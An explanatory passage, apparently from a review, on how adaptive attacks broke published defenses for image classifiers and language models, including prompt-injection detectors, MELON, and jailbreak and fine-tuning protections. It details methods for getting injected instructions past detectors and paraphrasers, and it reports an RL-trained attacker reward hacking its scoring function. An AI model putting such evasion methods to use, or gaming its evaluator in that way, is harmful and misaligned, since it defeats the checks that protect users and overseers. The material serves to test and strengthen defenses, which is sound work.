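The second term falls as the output for $t$ rises above the others, and $\kappa$ sets the margin required. The constant $c$, found by trial, balances the size of the change against success. Carlini and Wagner built $G$ to be mostly linear because no value of $c$ would work if the second term varied by several orders of magnitude during the search. The attack succeeded on every MNIST image, and the average distance from the original rose only from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it.

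Other detectors required different changes to the attack. One compared the values in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images that had the same label, and rejected images that looked untypical. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack's objective, which disappeared once an image looked as typical as the median training image. They first fooled the classifier and then adjusted the image until it passed the detector. The average distance from the original images rose to 3.81 on MNIST, enough for people to begin to notice the change. The detector had never worked on CIFAR-10, because it rated 80% of adversarial examples as more typical than the images they came from.

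Another method blurred each image before classifying it, which corrected 80% of the adversarial examples that were only just misclassified. But blurring is a simple average over neighboring pixels, so an attacker can treat it as one more layer of the network. When Carlini and Wagner did so, they could fool the classifier with changes to the image no larger than those needed without the blur.

Six of the ten methods did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who knew nothing about the defense. Carlini and Wagner found that, against fitted attacks, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. For every method, they could make adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 that a person could not tell from the originals. The attacker did not always need the detector's weights. In one test on MNIST, a transfer attack succeeded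 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same attack needed on an undefended network.

### A first objective that failed

The most resistant of the ten methods used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. The detector ran each image through 30 random versions of the network and rejected it if the outputs varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked this detector with a combined function like $G$, but it still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the problem to the measure of variation, which used probabilities instead of logits. The size of this measure changed so much during the search that no value of $c$ worked.

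Carlini and Wagner then left the detector's formula out of the objective. They drew several random versions of the network, kept them fixed, and searched for an image to which all of them gave the same wrong label. If enough versions give the same label, a new random version will very probably give it too, so the variation is low and the detector accepts the image. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as usual, though still too small to see, and Carlini and Wagner called this defense the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

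In both attempts, the attackers had complete knowledge of the defense and designed the attack for it. Someone who stopped after the first attempt could have truthfully reported that the detector caught 60% of adaptive attacks.

### Thirteen defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of researchers who tested their defenses with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer defenses were robust as a result, Tramèr's team chose thirteen from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Using only existing techniques, they found an attack on each defense that did substantially better than its developers' own tests. The developers of twelve of the thirteen replied and confirmed the results.

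"Nearly all" slightly overstates how many of these thirteen defenses were tested with adaptive attacks. In their accounts of individual defenses, Tramèr and colleagues mention three papers with no explicit analysis of such attacks. The other developers had tried, but their attempts fell short for several reasons. Some reused an attack that had broken an older defense without working out what the new one required. Some ran a suitable attack for too few steps, and others wrote objectives too complicated to optimize.

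The detector in "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" is an example of the last problem. It rejects an image if random noise changes the network's output too much, or if an attack needs unusually many steps to change the label. Natural images usually pass both checks. The developers' adaptive attack added up four loss terms, one for the classifier and three for the checks, to try to improve them all at once. Tramèr and colleagues started with an adversarial example that the network misclassified with high confidence. Such an example passes the noise check but fails the other because it is too far from any other label. They then moved it in a straight line toward the original image, using a binary search to find a point that passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector caught none of the images.

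Tramèr and colleagues group what they learned into seven themes, numbered T0 to T6.

- *T0: Keep the attack simple.* Start with gradient descent on a suitable loss and add a component only when that fails. When a simple attack fails, it is easier to find out why.
- *T1: Attack the full defense.* One defense compressed each image before classifying it. Its developers made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and showed that compression undid them. Every step of the compression had a usable derivative, so Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack on the compression and classifier together. It had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network.
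- *T2: Find the parts that matter.* A "generative" classifier used three networks and random sampling to compute four terms for each label. Only one term varied much between labels, and an attack on that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%. In another defense, which combined many networks through an error-correcting code, the developers had followed the networks with functions that made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these functions before computing the gradients.
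- *T3: Choose an objective that suits the defense.* One network mapped each image to a point in space and answered with the label whose fixed center was nearest. Standard attacks converted the distances into probabilities first, which gave poor gradients. Tramèr and colleagues simply moved the image's point toward the center of a wrong label.
- *T4: Use a consistent loss function.* A higher loss should always mean a stronger attack.
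- *T5: Optimize the loss properly.* The developers of one ensemble, a group of networks that classify jointly, had attacked it for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack removed the rest. Another defense, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer, so the loss jumps after tiny changes to the image. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image smoothed out the jumps.
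- *T6: Train against a strong attack.* Several of the thirteen defenses repeated the mistake made with thermometer encoding, whose developers combined it with adversarial training but trained against a weak attack.

Results for seven of the defenses on CIFAR-10 show how much the outcomes varied:

| Defense | Limit per pixel | Accuracy in earlier tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
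| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Diverse ensemble | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Nearest fixed center | 0.031 | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Mixup inference | 0.031 | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 0.031 | 50% | 32% |
| One detector per label | 0.031 | 55% | 37% |

The last three kept a good part of their accuracy, but it may not have come from the defenses themselves. Mixup inference blends each image with random others before an adversarially trained network classifies it. The same network had 42.5% accuracy without blending, so the blending added almost nothing. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its accuracy was 32%, while the same type of network reached over 40% with adversarial training alone.

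### Consistent loss functions

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values result in strictly stronger attacks, and they found inconsistent losses in several of the thirteen evaluations. Even a perfect optimizer may maximize an inconsistent loss without fooling the defense. This problem is separate from poor gradients, which make a loss hard to optimize.

The last defense in the table provides the clearest case. It has a separate detector for each label, trained to give high scores to images with that label and low scores to altered images of anything else. The system answers with the label whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if even that score is too low. Its developers attacked it by maximizing the highest score among the wrong labels:

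$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \neq y} h_i(x').$$

Here $h_i$ is the score from the detector for label $i$, and $y$ is the true label. Raising a wrong label's score doesn't help the attacker if the true label's score rises as well. Suppose an attacker has two candidate changes to a picture of a panda, and the system rejects images whose highest score is below 1.

| | Panda | Bus | Cat | Developers' loss | Bus minus the best other score | Answer |
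|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | Panda |
| Change A | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | −2 | Panda |
| Change B | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | Bus |

The developers' loss ranks A, which achieves nothing, above B, which fools the system, so better optimization would only make A easier to find. Tramèr and colleagues built their attack on the difference in the sixth column, which ranks the two correctly. For each wrong label, they raised its score relative to the highest of the others until it was clearly ahead, then raised the score itself to avoid rejection. Taking the best result for each image reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of natural images.

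Tramèr and colleagues had expected this defense to survive. It was simple, its developers had written an attack specifically for it, and "the authors seemed to have done everything right". The 37% is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, but they doubt that anyone could lower it much. Doubling the steps and using ten random starts lowered it by only one more percentage point.

An attack doesn't always need a consistent loss. Another of the thirteen defenses takes a majority vote of three networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, since an attacker needs only two of the three votes, but they tried it first because it was easy. The attack reduced accuracy to 1.5%, so they saw no need for a better loss.

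### "The Odds are Odd"

One detector shows the whole process, from reading the paper to the final attack. "The Odds are Odd" assumes that adversarial examples are more sensitive to random noise than natural images are. Let $y$ be the label that the network gives an image $x$, and $i$ any other label. The detector measures how far the lead of $y$ over $i$ drops, on average, when it adds noise $\delta$ to the image. Writing $z$ for the logits, the drop is

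$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} \;+\; \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}.$$

The detector rejects the image if the drop exceeds a threshold for any label $i$. The developers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. They had tried projected gradient descent, a version of it that averaged over the noise, and an attack that finds the smallest successful change. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning sign in these results, so they examined $s_1$ and $s_2$ separately to see why each attack had failed.

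Suppose the attacker wants a picture of a panda to pass as a bus and the threshold is 2. Illustrative leads for "bus" over "panda" might be:

| Image | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Average lead with noise ($-s_1$) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a bus | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Projected gradient descent | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Smallest successful change | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| Projected gradient descent averaged over noise | 30 | 26 | 4 |

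Projected gradient descent makes the network far more confident in the altered image than it is about a real bus, so $s_2$ is abnormally large. The smallest successful change leaves the image right beside the boundary between the two labels, where noise easily changes the label back, so $s_1$ is large. Averaging over the noise makes the image more stable but does not reduce the excessive confidence. The developers had adapted the attack to the detector's randomness but had not changed the objective.

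This suggested that an attacker should aim for ordinary confidence and ordinary stability at once. Tramèr and colleagues picked a natural image $x_t$ from another class and tried to copy its logits:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

The resulting image has the logits of a typical bus, so the bus logit leads the others by a normal amount. The attack always fooled the classifier, but the detector caught 17% of the images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it used ten kinds. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the same objective over the noise, so that noisy versions of the image would match the bus too. The detector caught none of the new images, although it rejected a small share of natural images.

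Other researchers independently found a very similar attack. Tramèr and colleagues expected the attack to do badly against a detector built on an adversarially trained classifier, because copying logits from one class to another is hard with such a classifier. They left that combination for others to test.

### How long a fitted attack takes

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, recorded his screen while he broke a new detector, which left an unusually exact record of the time it took. The detector's developers plant a backdoor in the network during training, so that a fixed pattern makes the network give a predictable wrong answer. Ordinary attacks then tend to produce images whose hidden-layer values resemble those of images with the pattern. The detector compares each new image's values with the average for images with the pattern,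 called the signature, and rejects close matches.

The developers reported an area under the curve (AUC) of at least 0.97 against existing attacks. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random natural one, so guessing gives 0.5. They claimed an AUC of 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attacks, which could make changes 6.3 times larger.

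Carlini began with the most common kind of objective, the classifier's loss minus a weight times the similarity to the signature. He tried weights by hand, found 5 too small and 10 too large, and settled on 8, which reduced the AUC to 0.46. The developers had tried an objective of the same form without success, and he could not explain why his worked.

A weighted sum can still waste effort, because the attack may keep raising the classifier's loss after the label is wrong. Carlini's second version checked the label at every step. It worked only on the detector when the label was wrong, and otherwise worked on the classifier, leaving out any part of the step that would affect the similarity to the signature. Within the original limit on changes, the AUC fell to 0.02, meaning the detector almost always rated the adversarial image as less suspicious than the clean one. Keeping the signature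 secret did not help, because an attacker can estimate it by averaging the hidden values of ordinary adversarial examples.

All of this took Carlini two and a half hours from when he first opened the code. He calls that typical and says the attacks on the thirteen defenses took similarly long. But he had been breaking defenses for years and had the developers' code, so his time is a poor guide to how long a newcomer would need. He also broke only the baseline version. The developers added more randomness and more layers before their paper appeared, and he left open whether a stronger attack could defeat the amended defense.

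### Dummy classes and model inversion

In 2026, a standard attack could still have the wrong target. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied defenses that give each real label a "dummy" partner, so a classifier with ten labels has twenty outputs. The developers train it to label ordinary panda images "panda" and adversarial ones "dummy panda", and the system reports either output as "panda".

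The usual condition for a successful attack is that some output exceeds the true label's. For true label $y$ and $K$ real labels, with the dummy partner of $y$ at position $y+K$, the usual condition and the correct one are

$$z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i < 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(z_y, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i < 0.$$

If "panda" has a logit of 2, "dummy panda" 6 and "bus" 1, the first expression is −4 and the attack seems to have worked. But the second is 5, and the system still answers "panda". An attack on the true label alone tends to push altered pandas to the dummy, because the developers trained the network to send them there. The usual loss is inconsistent in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, because an attacker could optimize it perfectly without changing the system's answer.

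Yu and colleagues wrote a loss that pushes the image away from both "panda" and "dummy panda", with more weight on whichever is currently higher. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the results for three versions of the defense were:

| Training method combined with dummy classes | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | Fitted attack, 100 steps | Fitted attack, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
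| MART | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency training | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

The fitted attack surpassed AutoAttack's final result against the first version in three steps. That version's remaining accuracy was 29.52%, while Tramèr and colleagues had measured over 40% under the same limit for an adversarially trained network without dummy classes. The first version therefore looks weaker, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different training runs and different attacks.

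Tramèr and colleagues had anticipated cases like this with an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. Developers can do this by accident if they keep the designs that score well against a standard attack, since a design may score well by exploiting a gap in the attack's objective.

With the model inversion defenses described earlier, the fixed part was the attack's settings. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* tried two other loss functions, each with a learning rate ten times higher, and kept the best result. The study measured the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier recognized as the right person. On FaceScrub, a dataset of faces, the main results were:

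| Network | Published settings | Best of the settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |

The undefended network also leaked more, so part of each increase came from a generally stronger attack. But the gap between no defense and NegLS shrank from about 72 percentage points to 28. NegLS trains the network with an unusual loss that weakens the gradients attackers rely on, and one of the new attack losses used the same idea. Otherwise the attack was barely tailored to NegLS, since the study applied the same few changes to every network. On a second dataset, CelebA, the increase for NegLS was only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Either NegLS protects that data better, or these changes don't work well against it there.

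The results also depended on which classifier judged the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained network, one classifier recognized 43.0% of the faces, while another, which had adversarial training, recognized 90.1% in the same images. For the undefended network, the rate fell from 82.3% with the first classifier to 46.3% with the second.

### Did the critics choose weak defenses?

A skeptic could reply that people who write papers about broken defenses choose ones they expect to break, and that failed attacks are less likely to be published. A long list of broken defenses might then reflect the critics' choices more than the state of the field.

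Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors are fairly safe from this objection, since they came from the first seven papers to appear. Tramèr and colleagues used more judgment. Each defense had to have passed peer review at one of the three conferences and had to illustrate an idea clearly. If two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they kept only one. They report on every defense they initially selected and say they did not choose which results to present after seeing how the attacks turned out.

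That rules out hiding the defenses that survived, but the researchers' expectations could still have influenced which ones they selected. They chose "The Odds are Odd" partly because they thought it relied on a common misconception, and ME-Net at first seemed to them to resemble defenses others had already broken. But they expected the nearest-center defense to be a strong candidate, looked for the strongest ensembles they could find, and thought the one with a detector for each label would resist their attacks. The defenses are varied and respectable, but they are not a random sample.

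Even a random sample of thirteen could miss defenses that work. If one defense in five could withstand such attacks, all thirteen would still fail about 5.5% of the time ($0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$). The study therefore doesn't show what share of all published defenses would fail. It does show that reviewers at a leading conference could accept a badly wrong adaptive evaluation by a defense's own developers, and that this happened with many kinds of defense. The honeypot and dummy-class papers each examined a single defense or family of defenses, so they add examples of the problem but don't help measure how common it is.

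Tramèr and colleagues also say that they aimed to check the evaluations, and that some versions of the techniques behind the broken defenses may well improve robustness. ME-Net gives some support to this. When they removed its preprocessing and attacked the network alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, while an ordinarily trained network usually falls to about zero under such an attack. ME-Net's network had been trained only on masked and reconstructed images, without adversarial examples. They thought that training on damaged images might have taught it somewhat more robust features, as ME-Net's developers had suggested, but they did not rule out that a stronger attack would remove the remaining 10%.

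## Have defenses for language models followed the same pattern?

Defenses for language models have mostly followed the same pattern. Many had low attack success rates in their developers' tests and high ones once other people adapted their attacks to the defense. Attackers mainly try to misuse a language model in two ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page.

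Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, which are language models connected to tools for sending messages, editing files or making payments. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an invitation, and the invitation contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the files, and a program can check this from the agent's actions. It is harder to decide whether a reply to a jailbreak is harmful, so researchers often use another language model to judge it. In both cases the attacker can usually write any text they like, whereas tests on images limit the attacker to small changes.

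### Eight defenses against prompt injection

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (March 2025), Zhan, Fang and colleagues attacked eight defenses on two agents built on small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Three defenses tried to detect injections, four changed the agent's input, for example by adding a warning or paraphrasing the untrusted text, and one retrained the agent on injections it had resisted. The attacker had white-box access, and the tests used 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark.

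The basic attack added a string of text to the hidden instruction. Text is made of discrete units called tokens, so an attacker can't adjust it slightly in the way they can brighten a pixel. The attack instead used gradients to suggest replacement tokens, tried them, and kept the ones that made the agent more likely to begin the attacker's task. To get past a detector, Zhan and colleagues added it to the objective, much as Carlini and Wagner had done with image detectors:

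$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{detect}}.$$

The first term is low when the agent is likely to begin the attacker's task, and the second is low when the detector is likely to call the text harmless. One detector that had caught 61% of the original injections against the Vicuna agent caught 1% of the new ones.

All the adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of the cases. Without any defense or added string, the original injections had succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The added strings must therefore have made the attack stronger in general. To see how much of the improvement came from fitting the attack to the defense, Zhan and colleagues compared strings optimized against an undefended agent with strings optimized against the defense.

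| Defense | Agent | Strings for the undefended agent | Strings for the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting improbable text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Rejecting improbable text | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

The first defense rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability, which includes most of the gibberish that the basic attack produces. The attack fitted to this defense used a method that generates more natural text. The attacker got past the paraphrasing defense by adding a second string that made the paraphrasing model reproduce the first.

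These were small models, and the attacker had their weights. The study tested each defense alone and did not measure how much the defenses interfered with ordinary tasks.

### Twelve defenses in four families

Seven months later, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses of four types, some of them on much larger models. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Tramèr, who had led the study of thirteen image defenses.

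- *Prompting.* Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO searches for a prompt that discourages harmful answers.
- *Training.* Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- *Filtering.* Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector to block suspicious text.
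- *Secret knowledge.* Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel, for example, asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the untrusted text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it.

Most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues blame the common practice of testing with fixed attacks. Their own attacks all repeat the same four steps:

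1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Score how well each one works against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the method of proposing candidates, and start again.

They used four kinds of attacker. The first uses gradients, but they consider such attacks unreliable on text and tried them only on RPO. The second is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The third is a search program in which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrites earlier attempts based on how the system responded and how a critic scored them. The fourth is human attackers. For each defense, the team picked the attackers it thought most likely to succeed, then checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only exploited flaws in the scoring.

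The clearest comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack was a standard template supplied with the benchmark, and the adaptive attack was the search program, with up to 800 queries per case. The first two columns of results in the table are for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, because MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

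| Defense | Fixed | Adaptive | Fixed, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% reported, 5% when rerun | 96% | – | – |

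The GPT-5 Mini results show how little a fixed test can reveal. The template failed every time, even with no defense, so a developer could have added any of these defenses and truthfully reported an attack success rate of 0%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 47% to 81% of the time. Some of the defenses may have helped on this model, since several of these rates are well below the 75% for the undefended agent. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search would raise the rates, but they did not run one.

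PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. It is unclear how much resistance would remain if someone adjusted the detector to block harmless text less often.

The other four defenses were tested on different benchmarks, mostly following each defense's own paper. The trained attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform a different task from the one assigned with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. Because the tasks and attackers differ, Nasr and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the defenses.

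### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

The trained attacker began as a language model without safety training, so it would not refuse to write attacks. It received the methods section of the paper describing the defense. Each session had five rounds. In each round, the attacker proposed a text, then saw the defended system's response and a score. The session's result was the best of the five scores.

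The researchers ran 32 sessions for each case and used the scores to update the attacker's weights. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each session with the others in its group. If most sessions score about 4 and one scores 7, the update makes the choices in that session more likely. The attacker therefore learns across sessions through changes to its weights, in addition to using what it sees within each session.

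For StruQ and MetaSecAlign, the score measured how likely the model was to produce the output the attacker wanted. For Data Sentinel, it also measured how likely the detector was to repeat its secret key, with 1.5 times the weight, so a text could score well only if it redirected the main model without stopping the detector from repeating the key.

Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's simple early attempts all scored badly. Midway through training, it found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of the defense. Scores rose more gradually against the other defenses. Someone who had stopped the Data Sentinel run early would have seen low scores and no sign that they were about to improve.

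The attacker also exploited the researchers' scoring function. In the StruQ experiment, it could choose both the target phrase and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This earned high scores but did not show whether StruQ worked. Nasr and colleagues call this reward hacking and recommend using scoring functions that closely match real success, and reading the attacks instead of relying on one automatic measure.

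In that experiment, the scoring function was an evaluator and the attacker was a policy trained on its scores. Using only these scores and no gradients, the attacker found the gap between what the researchers measured and what they wanted.

### Attacking MELON with and without knowledge of it

An attacker can adapt by studying a defense's design or by using feedback from it, and the MELON experiment helps separate the two. MELON runs an agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a neutral instruction to summarize the untrusted text the tools returned. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from that text rather than the user, so MELON flags an injection.

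The search program first attacked MELON on the model Llama-3.3-70B without any description of the defense. It succeeded in 76% of cases by chancing on texts that triggered the harmful action only in the real run. When the researchers gave it full knowledge of the paper and the implementation, it soon found a general way to make a text have different effects in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

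Knowing MELON's design therefore raised the attacker's success rate by 19 percentage points, but the attacker got most of its success through feedback alone. The 19 points are a rough estimate, because they come from one defense on one model and Nasr and colleagues say results vary a lot between runs of the search. But hiding the design clearly did not protect MELON from an attacker who could keep testing it.

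### The human competition

People were better attackers than the search program. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, using five defenses and ten models. Participants collectively solved every challenge. They wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised their text. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defense was present. The scoring favored short attacks, which encouraged people to keep improving attacks that already worked.

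The researchers also compared people with the search program on 29 combinations of defense, model and task.

| Attacker | Scenarios solved |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, up to 800 queries | 69% |

The comparison between the first and last rows is not quite fair, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the program had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, two did worse than the program. Still, a developer who had used only the automatic attack would have missed nearly a third of the failures that people found. This differs from image classifiers, where simple programs had outdone people.

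Most submissions failed. For example, only 0.2% to 0.3% succeeded against GPT-5 Mini protected by Prompt Sandwiching. This low success rate per attempt means that a typical attempt will fail, but the high success rate per scenario means that some participant will eventually get through. The rate per attempt was also unreliable for comparing defended agents with undefended ones. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. PromptGuard probably did not weaken the agents. Differences in who took part, or in what they had already learned, could produce the same result.

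### Fixed and adaptive attacks in 2026

A June 2026 study found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defenses and its own new one, RETA, on two small models. It used five fixed attacks and six adaptive ones, and recorded the highest success rate among attacks of each type. On Qwen3-4B, that rate averaged 21.7% under fixed attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones across the seven existing defenses.

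| Defense on Qwen3-4B | Strongest fixed attack | Strongest adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% |

The two columns cover different sets of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so He and colleagues ran them on only 40, chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded there on the undefended model. Some of the increase may therefore come from easier cases. The undefended model gives a rough estimate of this effect, because it had no defense to adapt to and its attack success rate still rose by 11 percentage points. The average rise for the seven defenses was 20 points, and PIGuard's was 44. For the defenses that looked best under fixed attacks, the rise was far larger than easier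 cases seem likely to explain.

MetaSecAlign's 25% here is much lower than the 96% that Nasr and colleagues measured, although both studies used similar genetic searches. The later study tested a much smaller model, allowed 200 queries instead of 800, and wrote its attacks with a 4-billion-parameter model instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The weaker attacker also matters for RETA, which kept attack success below 10% against all six adaptive attacks on both models. RETA trains an agent to reason, before each tool call, about whether the call follows from the user's request. The training examples come from an attacker rewarded for finding varied methods. An earlier version of the training used adaptive attacks without that reward, and most of them followed two templates. That model did better on average, but genetic search still succeeded 40% of the time, and the success rate of one unfamiliar type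 of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

RETA's results are better evidence than the fixed tests behind MetaSecAlign's reported 2%. But the 7.5% figure represents only three of 40 cases, and the genetic search received a description of what it could observe, not of how RETA works. An independent team with a stronger attacker and the full design might do considerably better.

Jailbreak results on newer models are harder to fit into the pattern. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

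| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search with feedback | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The third row covers only some kinds of request. Tree search tries several rewritings, drops the weak ones and develops the others. Against Opus 4.8, it succeeded on at least eight times as many requests, proportionally, as fixed templates did. The reported success rates differ by a factor of 50 because the 0.17% for templates counts each of the six templates tried on a request as a separate attempt, while tree search counts once per request however many prompts it tries. The templates succeeded 80 times in all, so they worked on at most 80 requests, or about 1%.

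The overall success rates stayed below 10%, compared with 90% or more in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The newer models may be harder to break, but the attacker was also weaker. It was a fairly small open model that ran general-purpose methods for a few steps, without knowing how Anthropic had defended its models. Franco also notes that the judges saw only answers that an initial scorer had flagged, so any successes the scorer missed were not counted. Success rates were also higher than average in particular areas. For example, tree search against Opus 4.8 succeeded on 18.6% of requests concerning child safety.

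Attacks did not always need much feedback to be strong. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording did almost as well as tree search. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the comparison with Fable 5 is uncertain. Still, on Fable 5.1, a new attack needed little feedback to do far better than old templates had done on the other two models.

Defenses for models with public weights have failed in a related way. These defenses try to stop people from removing a model's safety training by training it further on harmful examples. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen of them in *A Few Steps Further* and tested six on four models. Developers had usually tested such defenses against an attacker with a fixed amount of training, so the new attack trained for longer. In all 72 runs, the defended model became more harmful than it was at release, although one defense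 kept harmfulness low on one model. Some attacks also damaged the model's general abilities.

### Is unlimited computation a fair assumption?

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a lot of computation. A critic could object that real attackers have limited budgets, and a defense is worth having if it makes attacks expensive enough to deter most people.

Like Athalye and colleagues, they reject a limit on the attacker's computation, because they wanted to find out whether the defenses work, not how much computation it takes to break them. Defenses can still rely on computational difficulty. Breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has, but a defense that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors offers no comparable protection. They leave for future work the question of how little computation such attacks could require.

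Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attackers, but many of their attacks needed few attempts. When the search program succeeded on AgentDojo, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. It usually gained little after the first 100 to 200. In Franco's tests, the first of three search steps produced about half of the successes against each Fable model. The training runs and the competition took more resources, but a determined group could carry out either.

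A limit on queries may be more realistic than a limit on computation. A company can slow down or suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious requests, so a defense that fails after 100 attempts might last much longer. But this protects the system only if the attacker has to test attacks on it. Someone who can download the same model and detector can test attacks privately and submit only the finished one.

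## Can a machine fit the attack without a human expert?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen attacks that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If they were right, the record of broken defenses is weaker evidence about evaluators than it seems. Experts broke those defenses by reading papers and code, but a policy in training only receives scores from its evaluator, so it would be a much weaker attacker.

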